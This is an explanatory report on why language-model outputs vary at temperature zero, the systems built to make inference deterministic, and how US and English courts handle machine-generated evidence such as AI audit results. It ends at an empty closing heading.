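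## Why the same prompt can produce different outputs

When a language model runs the same prompt twice, the probabilities it computes for the next token often differ in the last few digits. Computers round the result of every addition, so the total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added, and a server doesn't always use the same order. At temperature zero, these differences are the main reason a model judge can return different text, and sometimes a different verdict, for the same transcript.

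### Random sampling and the seed

Reusing the seed should repeat the software's random choices at temperatures above zero, but it may not on a shared server. Servers process requests in batches, and a request can move to a different place in the batch when others finish. If the random numbers belong to places in the batch, a request that moves may get a different number than it got last time. *CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving each request its own random number generator.

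Once the seed fixes these choices, any variation that remains must come from the probabilities themselves.

### Why the order of addition matters

Models store numbers in floating point, a format that keeps a fixed number of significant digits and records the position of the decimal point separately. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains the consequences using a format that keeps three significant digits. In that format, 1230 + 23.4 comes to 1250, because the exact answer, 1253.4, has too many digits and must be rounded.

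Now add 1000, 4 and 4, rounding to three digits after each step:

$$(1000 + 4) + 4 \;\to\; 1000 + 4 \;\to\; 1000$$

$$1000 + (4 + 4) \;\to\; 1000 + 8 \;\to\; 1010$$

The exact sum is 1008. In the first line each 4 is rounded away, but in the second line the two 4s together are large enough to change the third digit. Both answers follow the rules of the format. When Thinking Machines added eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, using a much more precise format, it got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the true sum of zero.

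Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three decimal digits. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 1.00012, which BF16 stores as exactly 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits, so its rounding errors are far smaller, but the order of addition can still change the result.

### How other people's requests change the order

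Language models usually run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel using programs called kernels. Thinking Machines argues that the kernels that generate text don't add numbers in the order that parts of the GPU finish their work. It therefore considers the popular explanation that language models' outputs vary because this order is unpredictable to be mostly wrong. It multiplied the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times and got bitwise identical results.

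The order changes when the size of the batch changes. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a kernel that adds up rows of four numbers on two processors. If the batch contains only one row, the kernel splits it in half so that neither processor is idle, and then adds the two halves. If there are four rows, both processors have enough to do, so each takes whole rows and adds them from left to right. With three-digit rounding and a row containing 1000, 4, 4 and 4, the results differ:

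| Rows in the batch | Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1000 + 4) + (4 + 4) | 1010 |
| 4 | ((1000 + 4) + 4) + 4 | 1000 |

The server is deterministic in that the same set of requests would produce the same outputs. But each user controls only their own requests, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor reproduce. Other people's requests affect a user's calculation only by changing how the kernel divides up the work, without their text entering the calculation.

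Thinking Machines calls the missing property batch invariance, which means that a request's output doesn't depend on how many other requests the server processes with it. Servers with other kinds of chips can also lack it, and so can an auditor's own machine. If the auditor submits 1,000 transcripts at once, the software will group them into batches, and a different grouping on the next run may change the rounding.

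### From a rounding error to a different answer

Most rounding differences have no visible effect because the most probable token stays the same. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. Another run gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so at temperature zero the two runs picked different words. Each run then continued from its own text, so later tokens could differ even without further rounding differences.

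Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature zero, and generated 1,000 tokens each time. It got 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When Thinking Machines repeated the test with batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

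Both birthplaces are correct, so counting distinct texts exaggerates how much the content varied.

In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern of long agreement followed by rapid divergence. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then again on a busy server. Usually the first several hundred tokens of the two answers matched, and some answers matched for all 512. But after the first difference, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

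Longer outputs are more likely to diverge because they contain more chances for a near-tie. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, give a way to estimate how much more likely. They define the margin between the top two tokens as

$$g = \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are their probabilities. A margin of 0.1 means that the top token is about 10% more probable than the runner-up. Roughly 1% of the positions they measured had a margin below 0.1, and below that level the share was roughly proportional to the margin. In BF16, moving to another type of GPU typically changed the margin by about 0.06. A token flips if the change is larger than the margin and goes in the wrong direction, which it does about half the time. The chance of a flip at any one position is therefore roughly

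$$p \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 0.1 \times 0.06 = 0.003$$

and the chance of at least one flip in $L$ tokens is $1 - (1-p)^L$. That gives 0.3% for a single token, 14% for a 50-token justification and 78% for a 500-token answer. These are rough figures, since they use one typical change in place of the full range of changes. Cooper and colleagues' more careful version gave rates that were typically about one and a half times those they measured.

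When a model judge answers only "Yes" or "No", a change of 0.06 in the margin can reverse the answer only if the probability of "Yes" is between about 48.5% and 51.5%. A judge that gives "Yes" a probability of 70% would keep the same answer. But if it writes a 50-token justification first, the wording may well change, and the new wording could move the 70% up or down. Asking for the verdict first would reduce this risk, but the judge would lose any benefit from reasoning before it answers.

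### How hardware changes benchmark scores

In a study presented at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in 2025, Yuan and colleagues tested how much these differences affect accuracy. They ran four fairly small models at temperature zero on 12 setups, covering every combination of two GPU types, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 requests.

The largest variation came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics contest. In BF16, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the setups. The paper's abstract reports this as "up to 9% variation", which could be mistaken for the gap between the best and worst results. A standard deviation that large across 12 results requires a gap of at least 17 points, or more than five of the 30 problems.

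With so few problems, each one is worth 3.3 points. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the same model's standard deviation was only about 1 point, even though the text of more than 90% of its answers diverged somewhere. Gains and losses on individual problems largely cancelled out.

The two models that don't reason at length varied by just under 2 points on the contest, less than the others. Their answers were much shorter, which gave rounding errors fewer chances to change a token. Four GPUs tended to produce more numerical variation than two, and small batches more than large ones.

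More precise arithmetic removed most of the variation. In FP32, the standard deviation on the contest fell to zero for all four models, and only 2.2% of the reasoning model's answers to the 500 problems diverged. But FP32 takes about twice the memory and time of BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore built LayerCast, which stores the model in 16 bits and converts each part to 32 bits just before using it. It uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

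They recommend FP32 for anyone who reports a single run at temperature zero. Otherwise they prefer reporting the average of many runs at a higher temperature, with its margin of error. That is reasonable advice for an audit that reports a rate. But if the supplier needs to replay each verdict, rare divergences are still a problem, and extra precision can't eliminate them. Cooper and colleagues found that reducing rounding error tenfold reduces flips only tenfold, and that flips don't stop at any level of rounding error.

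### Fixing the order, and what it costs

The direct fix is a batch-invariant kernel, which adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. In the four-number example, it would always split the row in half, even when there are enough rows to keep both processors busy. This makes the results identical, but the kernel can't use the fastest method for every batch size.

Thinking Machines timed a small model generating 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each. It took 26 seconds with the ordinary software and 55 with the batch-invariant version, or 42 after some improvement. For an auditor scoring 1,000 transcripts, an extra 16 seconds hardly matters. The slowdown matters much more to a company serving many customers at once. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang, a widely used inference engine (the software that runs a model and returns its answers). When one of the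 11 needed a deterministic answer, the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second.

Their own system, LLM-42, avoids slowing the other requests. It generates tokens with the ordinary fast kernels and periodically recomputes a block of them in a separate checking pass, which always has the same size and therefore the same order of addition. If the tokens match, the system releases them to the user. If one doesn't, the system keeps everything before it, substitutes the token from the checking pass and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results with those from the checking pass, because hidden rounding differences could otherwise affect later tokens.

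LLM-42 lets users ask for determinism on individual requests. When one request in 11 was deterministic, it produced 911 tokens per second, about 2% below the ordinary speed. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the uses that need determinism. A provider could in principle offer auditors replayable verdicts while running other customers' requests in the faster, non-deterministic mode.

Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, keeps the batch size constant. It processes each prompt by itself, so no other request can affect that stage. It then generates answers in batches of a fixed size, such as 256, and fills empty places with dummy tokens. This works because most ordinary kernels give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size doesn't change.

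CoRun produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant kernels in the same time. It wastes computation when there are few requests, because the server still has to process the dummy tokens. With one real request, CoRun was slower than batch-invariant kernels when the fixed batch size exceeded 64. An auditor with thousands of transcripts to score can keep the batch full most of the time, so padding suits that job well.

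The test of CoRun's determinism was fairly small. Zhao and colleagues ran 32 prompts on each of three models, alone and then together, and generated at most eight tokens per answer. All the answers matched, both in their text and in the exact probabilities of the chosen tokens. Requiring the probabilities to match makes the test much stricter than comparing text alone. Eight tokens would be far too few for a text-only comparison, given that the Feynman answers first differed at the 103rd token.

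The two teams disagree about how fast LLM-42 is when every request must be deterministic, as in an audit. Gond and colleagues found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on seven of eight workloads, while Zhao and colleagues found it slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. They used different models and server loads, and each team was testing its own system against a rival's. Zhao and colleagues also found that LLM-42 discarded 45% of its fast tokens on one model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. They suggest that a tiny rounding difference can change which subnetworks the model uses, and so change the result much more.

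### Getting the same answer on different GPUs

LLM-42 and CoRun guarantee identical results only on the same hardware and software. A rival auditor who tries to reproduce the judging may have a different type of GPU, and the engine may choose different kernels for it. The basic arithmetic can also differ, because the matrix units in Nvidia's GPUs round in undocumented ways that vary between generations.

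Cooper and colleagues ran three small models on four benchmarks at temperature zero, using three types of Nvidia GPU. With ordinary BF16 software, the models produced different text on at least two of the GPUs for between 31% and 100% of the problems in each benchmark. LayerCast reduced this to 0.51% or less.

Their own system, ReproFuse, performs the additions in the model's largest calculations in an order that depends only on the size of the calculation, not on the GPU. It uses ordinary arithmetic units, whose rounding follows a published standard, instead of the specialized matrix units. It also turns off autotuning, in which software tries several versions of a kernel and keeps the one that runs fastest on the local machine. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same autotuning search on all three GPUs, the search picked the same version on every GPU for only three of nine calculations.

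ReproFuse gave identical text on all three GPUs in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. In the twelfth, the text differed on one problem, but the final answer was the same. The difference came from the attention kernel, which relates each token to earlier ones and which ReproFuse doesn't fix. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast. Its kernels were slower than those that use the specialized units, typically taking 2.4 times as long to generate text and 5.6 times as long to read prompts.

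Cooper and colleagues also found a much simpler source of variation. One model's software inserts the current date into the system prompt, so tests that ran past midnight unintentionally sent different prompts. This alone caused up to 37.6% of prompts to diverge, and it looked like a hardware problem. An auditor should therefore save the full text the model received, including anything the software added.

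### Testing and proving determinism

SGLang and vLLM, another widely used engine, now both have modes meant to make outputs deterministic. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested these modes in September 2026 and found that neither always succeeded. They varied four things that shouldn't affect the result: the batch size, whether the engine read a long prompt in one piece or several, whether it read a given token in the prompt or generated it, and whether it reused stored results from an earlier prompt with the same opening. They checked whether the model's raw scores for the next token stayed bitwise identical.

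| Engine in deterministic mode | Model | Batch size | Prompt in pieces | Read or generated | Reused opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |
| SGLang, Triton attention kernel | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 3 of 384 | 13 of 14 |
| vLLM, FlashAttention 3 kernel | Gemma 3 4B | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, FlashAttention 3 kernel | Gemma 3 4B | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |

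SGLang also matched in every comparison on the Llama model when it used its FlashAttention 3 kernel. On Gemma, both engines had mismatches in every column with either kernel. Qin and colleagues compared raw scores, not text, so these counts don't measure how often answers changed. They also note that a mismatch isn't necessarily a bug.

The last column matters especially for model judges, because an auditor usually puts the same instructions at the start of every prompt. The engine may process those instructions once and reuse the stored results for the remaining transcripts. A transcript could then get slightly different scores if it came first in one run and later in another.

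Part of the difficulty was that nobody had formally defined what a deterministic engine should do. Qin and colleagues' definition compares any two runs that have the same configuration, the same prompt and the same starting state for the random number generator. In simplified form, it requires

$$(\ell_t, y_t) = (\ell'_t, y'_t) \quad \text{for every position } t \text{ that both runs reach}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the full list of raw scores at position $t$, $y_t$ is the token that the engine picks, and the primes mark the second run. The scores must agree in every bit. Other users' requests, the batch size and the stored results may all differ between the runs, so none of them can be allowed to affect the output.

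Qin and colleagues built an engine called Vosti to meet this definition, with a computer-checked proof in two parts. The first part proves that the engine always gives the kernels the right inputs, and that any stored result equals what the engine would get by recomputing it. The second proves that each kernel performs the same operations in the same order for a given request, whatever else is in the batch. By induction, two runs of the same request then produce the same text, because whenever their text so far matches, they get the same scores and pick the same next token.

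Vosti's outputs matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The proof for the engine took about 65,000 lines, compared with 14,000 lines of engine code. It assumes that the GPU and the compiler (the program that translates the kernels for the GPU) work correctly, and it covers only a single GPU with a fixed configuration. Vosti is also slower than the ordinary modes of both engines and than SGLang's deterministic mode.

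The definition does not require the output to be correct. As Qin and colleagues note, an engine that gave every token a score of zero and always returned the same token would satisfy it. A proof of determinism is therefore good evidence that others can replay a judge's verdicts, but it does not show the judge's sensitivity or specificity.

Determinism can also hide a near-tie. If a judge model gives two verdicts on a transcript almost equal probability, batch-invariant kernels will make it return the same one every time, but which one may depend on an order of addition that a programmer chose for speed. Runs with different seeds at a temperature above zero can reveal the near-tie, while replaying the same run can't.

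### What an auditor can get in practice

If the judge runs on a provider's servers, the auditor can't guarantee that the same prompt will produce the same output. OpenAI describes its seed setting as a "best effort" and returns a fingerprint that identifies its server configuration. When the seed, the fingerprint and the other settings all match, outputs will "mostly be identical". The fingerprint may change a few times a year when the company updates its systems. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* guide likewise refers to "(mostly) deterministic outputs". According to a user's post on the company's forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, OpenAI has marked the setting as deprecated, which usually means a company plans to remove it.

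Other providers give similar warnings. Microsoft says that some variation is "not uncommon" even when the seed and fingerprint match, and that it tends to increase with the maximum length of the answer. Anthropic warns that results at temperature zero "will not be fully deterministic". Cohere says that the same seed will produce the same tokens, but adds that updates to the model may invalidate the seed.

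An auditor who uses a hosted judge should save the settings and any fingerprint with every output. Others who rerun the judge should expect some differences.

An auditor who runs an open model on their own machines can get much closer to an exact replay. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* guide, a single setting turns on the deterministic mode, which also works at temperatures above zero if the user supplies a seed. The mode is still in beta, and the guide lists the models that vLLM's developers have tested with it. The list includes Llama 3.1, which passed all of Qin and colleagues' tests on vLLM, but not Gemma 3, which failed some tests in every category. An auditor should probably choose a judge from the list and confirm that it gives identical verdicts whether it scores the transcripts one at a time or in batches.

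A slower method needs no special kernels. The auditor can restart the engine and send the transcripts one at a time, in the same order, with nothing else running. The engine then receives the same work on every run, so on the same machine it should give the same results. At three seconds per verdict, 1,000 transcripts would take 50 minutes.

The audit report should specify the exact model files, the engine version, the type and number of GPUs, the number format, the seed and the full prompts, so that someone with the same equipment can repeat the run and compare the outputs bit by bit. A different GPU may produce slightly different text and, on a few borderline transcripts, a different verdict.

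## What courts require of machine-generated evidence

Suppose the pharmacy sues the supplier for exceeding the 8% limit and offers the audit as evidence. The supplier's lawyer points out that the model judge flagged 84 transcripts on one run and 79 on the next. No US rule of evidence excludes a finding just because a second run gave a different number. Courts ask whether the method is reliable, by which they mostly mean whether it gives correct results. To assess the method, they also need a description of what the auditor did.

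### Authenticity, admissibility and weight

An item of evidence is authentic if it is what the party offering it says it is. The supplier might deny, for example, that the 1,000 transcripts came from its assistant. In federal court, Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the pharmacy to offer only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the transcripts are genuine.

The trial judge decides whether evidence is admissible, meaning whether the jury hears it. For expert opinion, the party offering it must show that it is more likely than not reliable. The jury then decides the evidence's weight, meaning how far to believe it. If the judge admits the audit, the supplier can still tell the jury about the run that came out at 7.9%.

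Under Rule 901(b)(9), a party can authenticate the output of a process or system by describing that process or system and showing that it "produces an accurate result". This showing has to meet only the usual low bar for authenticity, and the rule doesn't mention repetition or error rates. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) comes from the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, which Judge Jesse Furman chairs. It includes a draft note stating that meeting Rule 901(b)(9) is not enough for admissibility when a machine's output amounts to expert opinion. For some electronic records, a written certificate can replace live testimony about authenticity, but the other side can still object that the information is unreliable.

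The hearsay rule generally excludes statements made outside the courtroom, because the other side can't cross-examine the people who made them. According to Furman's report, the rule is unlikely to apply to an AI system's output, since nobody can cross-examine a program. But a person wrote the audit report, so the rule may well exclude it if the pharmacy offers it alone. The auditor will usually have to testify and meet the requirements for expert witnesses.

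### Daubert, Frye and error rates

Rule 702 governs expert testimony in federal courts. The testimony must help the jury and rest on sufficient facts or data. It must also come from reliable principles and methods, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case.

The Supreme Court explained what "reliable" means in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). It suggested that trial judges consider whether a method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, whether standards control its use, and whether the relevant scientific community generally accepts it. A method can fail one of these factors and still be admissible. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Court extended the trial judge's duty to assess reliability to testimony from technical experts such as engineers, and confirmed that the factors are flexible.

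A footnote in *Daubert* bears on the choice between fixed code and a model judge. The Court noted that scientists distinguish validity (whether a principle shows what it is supposed to show) from reliability (whether applying it gives consistent results). It wrote that in cases about scientific evidence, "evidentiary reliability will be based upon *scientific validity*". A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees is reliable in the scientists' sense because its readings are consistent, but it would fail the Court's test because they don't show the actual temperature.

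Evidence from fixed code is therefore not automatically admissible. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed trial judges to exclude an opinion when there is "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. The supplier could argue that such a gap exists if an auditor counts numbers followed by "mg" and testifies about the rate of dosing advice, even though the count is the same every time.

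*Daubert* doesn't set a maximum error rate. An auditor who reports that a check misses 40% of violations has given the court a known error rate, but the court may decide that the rate is too high. The error rate also has to be measured on the kind of material being audited. A judge model's accuracy on a public benchmark is weak evidence of its accuracy on pharmacy conversations, as the studies of safety judges on unfamiliar material showed.

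New York and some other states use an older test from *Frye v. United States* (1923), in which a federal appeals court excluded evidence from an early lie detector based on blood pressure. Under *Frye*, the method behind the evidence must be generally accepted in its field. Judges applying the test don't directly assess how often the method is wrong, because they leave that judgement to the field's experts.

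General acceptance could be hard to show for model judges. Researchers use them widely, and an auditor could cite a large literature, but much of that literature warns against trusting a judge without checking it against human labels. An auditor would probably find it easier to show that the field accepts a validated judge with a corrected error rate than that it accepts a judge's unvalidated output.

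| Test | What the court asks | Does it require identical repetition? | Does it require a known error rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule 901(b)(9) | Could a jury find that the process gives an accurate result? | No | No |
| Rule 702 and *Daubert* | Is the method more likely than not reliable, and reliably applied? | No | No, but the known or potential rate is a factor |
| *Frye* | Does the relevant field generally accept the method? | No | No |

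Repeatability can still matter under Rule 702. If a judge model gives very different totals on the same files, its typical error can't be small, and the auditor may not have applied the method reliably. However, a variation of five flags either way in 1,000 transcripts is small compared with the bias that either a deterministic check or a judge model might have.

### Three answers from Copilot

A New York court dealt with varying AI output in *In re Weber* (2024). A beneficiary of a family trust claimed that the trustee had kept a property in the Bahamas for too long. His expert, Ranson, calculated what the trust would have earned by investing the money in a Vanguard fund instead. Ranson cross-checked the calculations with Microsoft Copilot, an AI chatbot.

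Ranson couldn't recall what he had asked Copilot, say which sources it had used or explain how it worked. The court therefore tried Copilot itself. It asked for the value of $250,000 invested in the fund from 31 December 2004 to 31 January 2021, and put the same question to Copilot on three court computers:

| Court computer | Copilot's answer |
|---|---|
| First | $949,070.97 |
| Second | $948,209.63 |
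| Third | A little more than $951,000 |

None of these matched Ranson's figure. The court acknowledged that the differences were not large but wrote that "the fact there are variations at all" called Copilot's reliability and accuracy into question.

The fund's past returns are fixed, so the question has one right answer once someone has decided how to treat dividends, fees and taxes. The variation therefore shows that at least two of the three values are wrong. They span about $2,800, or 0.3%, so at least one must be off by $1,400 or more.

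The variation among Copilot's three answers doesn't show how large the errors were. All three values might have been within a few thousand dollars of the truth, or all three might have been about $50,000 too high. Measuring the errors would have required calculating the value from the fund's published returns, even if the three answers had been identical. The court's discussion of Copilot gives no figure calculated that way.

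Because Ranson hadn't kept his prompt, the court had to write its own, and it may have tested a question he never asked. Nobody could tell whether his prompt had the right dates or whether Copilot's answer allowed for fees. Even if Copilot had been deterministic, nobody could have repeated his calculation without the prompt. If Ranson had saved the prompt, the answer and the assumptions behind it, an opposing expert could have checked the number with a spreadsheet, and the 0.3% difference would hardly have mattered.

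The missing record was therefore the more serious fault, and the court's ruling partly reflects this. The court held that lawyers must disclose AI-generated evidence before introducing it, and that such evidence should go through a *Frye* hearing, in which the court examines whether the method is generally accepted. It didn't ban evidence from systems whose outputs vary. Ranson had insisted that experts in the field generally accept Copilot for drafting reports, but he couldn't name a publication to support this. The court contrasted Copilot with DNA software that New York's highest court had allowed after a full hearing on its formulas and the published research.

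The court's reasoning was weaker where it relied on Copilot's description of itself, which is poor evidence of the chatbot's accuracy or its developers' views. The court asked Copilot whether it was accurate and reliable, received answers that recommended checking with experts, and inferred that the developers recognized the need for human supervision.

The Copilot discussion also didn't decide the case. The court had already rejected Ranson's calculations for other reasons, including that they covered years before the trust owned the property. He had estimated the closing costs of the sale at $20,000, but the records showed $38,070. That error was more than six times the spread of Copilot's answers. A spreadsheet would have repeated it exactly. *Weber* is a single trial-level court's decision, so other courts can follow it but don't have to.

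Experts have continued to use chatbots. CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* describes a multimillion-dollar lawsuit in which an expert used ChatGPT to help create his report.

### A judge who asked thirty times

A month before *Weber*, a federal appeals judge treated varying answers from chatbots as useful. In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), a robber had pointed a gun at a cashier, and the length of his sentence depended partly on whether he had "physically restrained" the cashier. The appeals court's earlier decisions settled the question. Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result and wrote a concurrence about whether language models could help courts find the ordinary meaning of a phrase.

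Newsom asked three models, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, for the ordinary meaning of "physically restrained". Their answers differed slightly, which worried him at first, so he put the same question to each model ten times. The 30 answers varied in length and wording but shared the idea that someone limits a person's movement by physical force or by some device or barrier. Newsom argued that slight variation was normal, because people asked the same question on the street would also answer slightly differently. He thought the variation itself gave some information about how people use the phrase.

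The two judges asked different kinds of question. A fund has one value on a given date, so any spread in the answers is error. The ordinary meaning of a phrase depends on how millions of people use it, and their usage varies, so a method that always returned a single definition could hide real disagreement. An auditor faces both kinds. For example, a performance review has only one word count, but people may disagree about whether its tone is constructive.

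However, the spread depends on the temperature setting as well as on how people speak. At temperature zero, most of it would disappear, even though people would still use the phrase in the same ways. Thirty answers from three models are also much weaker evidence than answers from 30 people because, as Kohli found, models share many of their errors. The common core of the answers is more informative than the size of the spread, and only a survey of people can show whether the variation among model answers matches the variation among people.

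Newsom was interpreting a legal text, not admitting evidence, and his concurrence doesn't bind other courts. But his method avoids Ranson's worst mistake. He published the question, the names of the models and the number of runs, so anyone can repeat the exercise and compare the answers, even if the wording differs.

### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies to witnesses, which may leave a gap. Suppose that instead of the auditor, the pharmacy calls an office clerk who pressed a button and printed the model judge's 117 flags. The clerk offers no expert opinion, so it isn't clear that Rule 702 applies, even though the printout contains conclusions that would otherwise come from an expert. According to Furman's report, law professor Andrea Roth gave the committee a real example involving Cellebrite, whose software extracts data from phones. She said that a court could currently admit the software's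 conclusions about who someone's key contacts were through an ordinary witness, without applying Rule 702.

To close this gap, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Report to the Standing Committee* (2025) recommended publishing a new Rule 707 on "machine-generated evidence" for public comment. Such evidence would have to meet Rule 702's requirements if a party offered it without an expert and Rule 702 would have applied to a witness giving the same opinion. The first draft exempted "simple scientific instruments". Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 to publish the proposed rule, with the Department of Justice dissenting.

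Of the 59 written comments received by the February 2026 deadline, Furman's report counts three that supported the proposed rule without reservation, 27 that supported it with changes and 27 that opposed it. The American College of Trial Lawyers' *Presentation with Hank D. Fellows Jr. on Proposed FRE 707* endorses the rule because AI outputs often function like expert testimony. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) shares the rule's goals but argues that its text would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. Other critics similarly worried that the rule would create a way to admit AI output without an expert.

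The Department of Justice told the committee that it would rather have no Rule 707. It considered the problem hypothetical, said that trial judges could already require an expert, and worried about the many common technologies that combine AI with other software. A federal public defender replied that her colleagues were already seeing such evidence in their cases. The disagreement is partly about who bears the burden, since prosecutors often offer machine output, while defendants usually have less access to the system and less money to challenge it.

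The committee then rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence" instead of all machine-generated evidence, drop the exemption for simple instruments and require advance notice to the other side. The new draft ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but "in exceptional circumstances" the court may rely on other proof. The committee preferred this draft to two stricter versions, one that always required an expert to establish reliability and another that also required an expert at trial.

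The draft note accompanying the new text covers both reproducibility and accuracy. It lists factors a court would usually consider, including what records the system keeps and "whether the output can be reproduced or audited". The list also includes whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, whether independent evaluators have examined it, and whether the opposing party has enough information about how it works.

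Error rates have a stronger role than reproducibility. According to the note, a party will ordinarily need an expert to show reliability, but "convincing validation tests and objective studies indicating a low rate of error" might be enough without one. Under the note, a court should usually exclude the output of a system that nobody can explain, but a party may overcome this by having an expert describe the training and show, for example through validation studies, that the error rate is low. The note doesn't suggest that reproducibility could make up for a missing explanation in the same way. This is a reason for an auditor with a limited budget to fund human labels before bitwise identical output.

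However, inconsistent results could hurt the audit at trial. The note suggests that the opposing party might challenge AI output by showing "prior inconsistencies", as a lawyer confronts a witness with an earlier statement. The supplier could rerun the model judge and show the jury every changed verdict. An auditor who had measured the flip rate beforehand and included it in the margin of error could answer this challenge well.

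### The decisions of 2026

On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to publish the revised draft for another round of comments. Furman's report says that members unanimously agreed to continue the discussion at a small conference in the autumn, with advice from AI experts and practising lawyers. They wanted help defining artificial intelligence and working out how parties could show that its conclusions are reliable. The Standing Committee, which supervises the drafting committees, met on 3–4 June and also decided not to recommend action, according to Proskauer.

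Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that any version of the rule would need more than three years to take effect. It suggested the wait might show whether the problem is big enough to need a rule.

*Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from the group Lawyers for Civil Justice, describes an October 2026 symposium to evaluate whether Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes were necessary. Under the deepfake draft, Rule 901(c), if one party produced evidence that an item was an AI fabrication, the other side would have to show that it was more likely than not genuine. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026), OpenAI and Meta warned around the time of the symposium that deepfakes could cause problems for the courts, but only 15 of 931 judges in a survey had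 faced a challenge of this kind.

The project seems to be losing momentum. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing the prominent project", amid concerns about burdens on litigators, the slow pace of rulemaking and the definition of AI. Rule 707 is not in force, so federal courts must still apply Rules 702 and 901 to AI output. The draft note has no legal authority, but its list of considerations is a sensible guide to what an opposing lawyer might ask.

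### Horizon and the English presumption

Rule 707 was drafted mainly out of concern about AI, but one of the worst failures of computer evidence involved conventional accounting software. From 1999, the UK Post Office kept its branch accounts on Horizon, a system supplied by Fujitsu. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmasters who ran the branches, and it prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases based on Horizon, including some brought by other authorities.

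In 2019, the High Court examined several Horizon bugs that could create false shortfalls in *Bates v Post Office*. In one case, a subpostmistress recorded the transfer of £8,000 in cash to a second branch. The screen didn't clear, so she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £32,000 instead of £8,000, which created a false shortfall of £24,000.

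Printing those accounts again would have given the same false figure. The bugs appeared only in some branches under particular conditions, which made them hard to find and easy to blame on the person at the counter. The Post Office cited the fact that most branches balanced most of the time as evidence that the system worked. But a low error rate across millions of transactions is weak evidence about any one disputed shortfall, especially when prosecutors select the branches where something went wrong.

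English law made computer evidence easier to use in 2000. Until then, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they relied on its records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, had concluded that this was impractical, and that most computer errors were either easy to notice or due to mistakes in the data people entered. Parliament repealed the section, and courts went back to an older presumption that a machine was in working order unless there was evidence to the contrary.

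A defendant can rebut the presumption, but the other side often holds the evidence needed to do so. Seema Misra, who ran a post office in Surrey, argued at her trial in 2010 that Horizon might be at fault, and her lawyers repeatedly asked for more data about it. The jury convicted her of stealing about £74,000 and she went to prison. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2021, along with 38 others, in *Hamilton v Post Office*. The court found that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability properly or to disclose what it knew. In 2024, Parliament passed a law that quashed hundreds more convictions.

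The presumption wasn't the only cause of the convictions, since proper disclosure might have prevented many of them even with the presumption in place. There is also a practical case for keeping some version of it, because without one prosecutors might have to prove that every till, phone and breath-testing device was working, even when nobody seriously doubts it. But a presumption that applies equally to a clock and a national accounting network gives a court no reason to ask how anyone tested the network.

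In January 2025, the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on how criminal courts in England and Wales should treat computer evidence. It proposed separating evidence that software generates, such as the shortfalls Horizon reported, from material that a device merely records, such as text messages and photographs. That distinction would be more useful than the one the revised Rule 707 draws between AI and other software. Rule 707 would probably not have covered Horizon's accounts. It might not cover a keyword check either, although the check could be less accurate than a model judge that the rule does cover.

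### What an AI audit would need

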